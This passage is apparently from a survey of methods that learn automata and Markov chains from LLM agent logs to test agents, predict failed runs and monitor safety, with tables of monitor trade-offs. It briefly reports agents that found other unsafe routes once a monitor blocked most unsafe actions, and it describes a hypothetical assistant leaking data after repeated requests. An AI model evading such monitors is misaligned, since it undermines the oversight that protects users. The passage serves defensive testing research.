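| EDSM | No negative example counts against it | 1 | 100% |
| Cho and colleagues | They end in the same activity | 25 | 99.9% |
| Alergia | Similar activities follow with similar frequency | 35 | 99.9% |
| k-Tails, *k* = 1 | The same activities can come next | 75 | 99.6% |
| k-Tails, *k* = 2 | The same pairs of activities can come next | 333 | 97.1% |
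| RPNI, stopped after two minutes | Negative examples show that it is safe | 59,510 | 64.6% |

The one-state automaton accepts every sequence, so it can replay any run, and a high replay score means little by itself. The 25-state automaton is more selective. Cho and colleagues' automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs across the eight datasets of real runs with outcome labels. But they accept any run in which each pair of neighbouring activities has occurred somewhere in the log.

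This makes them unsuitable for checking the support assistant's specification. Suppose the activities are V, A, R, "ok", "refuse" and "data". After A, the assistant gives data to verified users and refuses unverified ones, but the automaton reaches the same state after every history ending in A. It therefore allows a conversation that opens with A followed by "data", even if the developers have repaired the assistant so that this never happens. A model checker would then report a violation in a safe system.

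Cho and colleagues found that one automaton, built from the runs of four language models on a set of customer-service tasks, replayed each model's runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the order of activities more than the model does. A stricter comparison supports this view, since automata built from one model's runs could follow, on average, 96% to 99% of another's steps.

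### How many runs are enough

Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs a log needs to include every transition. Suppose there are *r* transitions, and each appears in a run with probability at least *p*. As in the PAC check on a hypothesis, the chance that *N* independent runs all miss a particular one is less than e^(−*Np*). The chance of missing at least one of the *r* transitions is therefore at most *r*e^(−*Np*). Setting this equal to δ gives

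*N* = (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ).

For the coding agent, with 51 transitions, *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × ln(1,020), or 693 runs.

The formula applies only if no transition is rarer than *p*. A transition that appears in one run in 10,000 has a 7% chance of appearing in 693 runs. Lowering *p* to include it would raise the requirement to 69,276 runs, and the tester would still have to assume that nothing rarer exists. In the coding dataset, rare commands kept appearing until run 1,200.

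The proof requires each transition to appear at least once, but the filter for one-off transitions then deletes most of those that appeared exactly once. If each transition occurs at most once per run, the bound on the chance of losing at least one transition rises from 5% to about 39%. A tester looking for forbidden actions should turn the filter off, because it could delete a disclosure that appears only once in the log.

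### Predicting which runs will fail

The automata are more useful for monitoring. Cho and colleagues replayed each run through its automaton and recorded how often the run visited each state, how long the messages in that state were, how many errors occurred and how surprising each step was. A classifier then used these features to predict whether the run had failed.

They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across nine datasets and was 0.89 on the one dataset that labels runs as safe or unsafe.

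The automaton accounts for only part of the performance. On the coding runs, a simple classifier scored 0.793 using only the sequence of activities, compared with 0.813 using the automaton's features, which also draw on the content of the messages.

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that stops a coding run when it loops too much or visits too few states. On average, it stopped runs about a third of the way through. It caught 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of the runs it stopped would have failed. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so stopping every run would have been right almost as often and would have caught every failure. A stricter rule caught 11.3% of the failures with no false alarms.

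The automata can also help developers locate common failures. Failed coding runs returned to earlier states about 55 times on average, compared with 25 for successful ones. Some failed runs got stuck in a loop of edits, while others finished early with a wrong solution. On one set of web-browsing tasks, however, successful runs looped more than failed ones, so a rule learned from one kind of agent may not apply to another.

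### Warning before an unsafe state

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) choose states by their relevance to safety. An expert writes a few predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the situation. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and at least one state is unsafe.

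The method counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another and turns the counts into a Markov chain. It adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that unobserved transitions do not get a probability of zero. If the agent left a state 30 times and one of three possible transitions never occurred, that transition gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. This figure comes from the added count and would be the same whether the true probability was zero or 5%.

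While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
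| Stops the agent below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor prevented most unsafe behaviour, but it also stopped the agent from finishing most tasks. Warnings gave a better balance.

They also tried the method on a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on separate safe runs. The average warning came 15.8 seconds ahead in the best scenario and 0.01 seconds ahead in the worst. With a threshold of 50%, the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 75%.

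Given enough runs, the method has a PAC guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true probability. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. The driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016 under a weaker guarantee, which assumes that transitions absent from the log never happen. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs for each task or scenario and acknowledge that this is too few for the guarantee to apply. An error of 0.1 would also be too large to distinguish a safe agent from one that fails in 5% of runs.

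The guarantee also assumes that the agent's next state depends only on its current one. If the only predicate for the support assistant were "verified", the chain would assign the same probability of disclosure to an unverified user's first and third requests, although the true probabilities are 0 and 100%. More runs would not correct this error, because it comes from the choice of predicates.

Cho and colleagues compared their classifier with their own version of ProbGuard on five datasets. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.94, and ProbGuard's was between 0.53 and 0.72. However, these datasets have no expert predicates, so Cho and colleagues used the activities as states, which removed ProbGuard's main advantage.

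Even an accurate monitor may not make an agent useful. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules. But they describe one experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet the agents found other unsafe routes and, in most settings, completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a mistake or safety violation.

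### Categories chosen by a language model

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to define the categories. It reads all the recorded runs of a task, proposes categories for the agent's actions and observed results, merges those with the same meaning, and labels each step. A category that mixes different kinds of step distorts the learned model, as a mixed symbol does in active learning.

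Alergia turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain. It merges two histories only if what follows them is statistically similar, so one category can have several states when earlier steps affect later ones. It therefore suits requirements such as "no data before V" better than Cho and colleagues' rule does, if the log contains enough runs to detect the difference.

The study is a proof of concept with one agent and 12 computer-security exercises. The agent attempted each exercise 20 times, with up to 20 turns each time. One of the chains has 57 states, but its 20 runs contain at most 400 steps, or about seven per state. In another exercise, every path in the chain led to success. Even if all 20 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

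To make the chains readable, the researchers removed loops and unlikely branches and merged groups of connected states. This reduced the chain with 57 states and another with 41 to 7 states each. In the 41-state chain, merging hid a step that mattered for success.

The chains contained useful information about how to complete the tasks. A much smaller language model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts on its own, and in 23 of 60 when a program tracked its position in the chain and suggested one step at a time.

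### Starting an active test from a log

None of these methods can discover what an agent would do in a situation missing from the logs. If no unverified user ever asked the support assistant for data three times in a row, no passive learner could find the disclosure that this sequence (AAA) triggers. An active tester could find it by trying the sequence, and could use logs to help choose which sequences to try.

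Researchers have combined active and passive learning before. *Human in the Loop* (2017) cites 2008 work by Dupont and colleagues, in which a passive learner asked a user membership queries while it merged states. Yang and colleagues combined the two on software from ASML. They first ran an active learner on 218 components, and it finished 112 of them within an hour each.

One of the unfinished components has 14 states and 144 inputs. Two of its inputs lead to paths that look identical until the third input after them. The conformance tester might have to try 144³ (about 3 million) input combinations from a single state to tell the paths apart, and it failed to tell them apart in eight hours. But this kind of behaviour was common when the machines were running, so the researchers expected logs to contain it. When they used logs and passively learned models to help find counterexamples for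 18 components, the active learner finished much faster and learned behaviour it had previously missed.

These logs helped because the missing behaviour occurred often. A tester looking for rare failures would instead use a log to avoid repeating what it already covers. The first step is to separate inputs from outputs, since a tester can send user messages and simulated tool results but cannot choose the agent's actions. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes an open-source library that has both passive and active learners for systems with separate inputs and outputs.

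The next step is to count how often each input followed each history. Suppose that in a log of the original support assistant, unverified users made a first request 6,000 times, a second in a row 400 times and a third never. A passive learner would probably merge these histories into one unverified state, in which A has 6,400 recorded refusals and looks thoroughly tested. But the prefix tree has no branch for A after AA, so the tester should look for gaps in the tree before merging any states. One query, AAA, would fill this gap and reveal the fault.

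If answers are random, branches with few observations also need more queries. Even with the 400 refusals of a second request, the 95% upper confidence bound on the disclosure rate is 0.75%.

Deeper faults remain difficult to find. Suppose the assistant gives in only after ten refusals, and the longest series of refusals in the log has six. The tester could reach the disclosure by extending that history with five more inputs. This would require trying at most 3⁵ = 243 continuations, compared with 3¹¹ = 177,147 sequences of eleven inputs from the start. But a large log contains thousands of histories, and the tester would not know which one to extend.

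The tester also has to treat the model learned from the log as a guess. Kruger and colleagues faced the same problem in their error-aware learning, where tests shortened to fit a wrong reference lose their guarantee. When a reference may be wrong, they alternate between the shortened tests and a full suite. They prove that this keeps the full suite's guarantee for systems with permanent errors.

None of the three studies of language-model agents used its model to choose new test inputs in this way. Wang and colleagues list active learning as future work.
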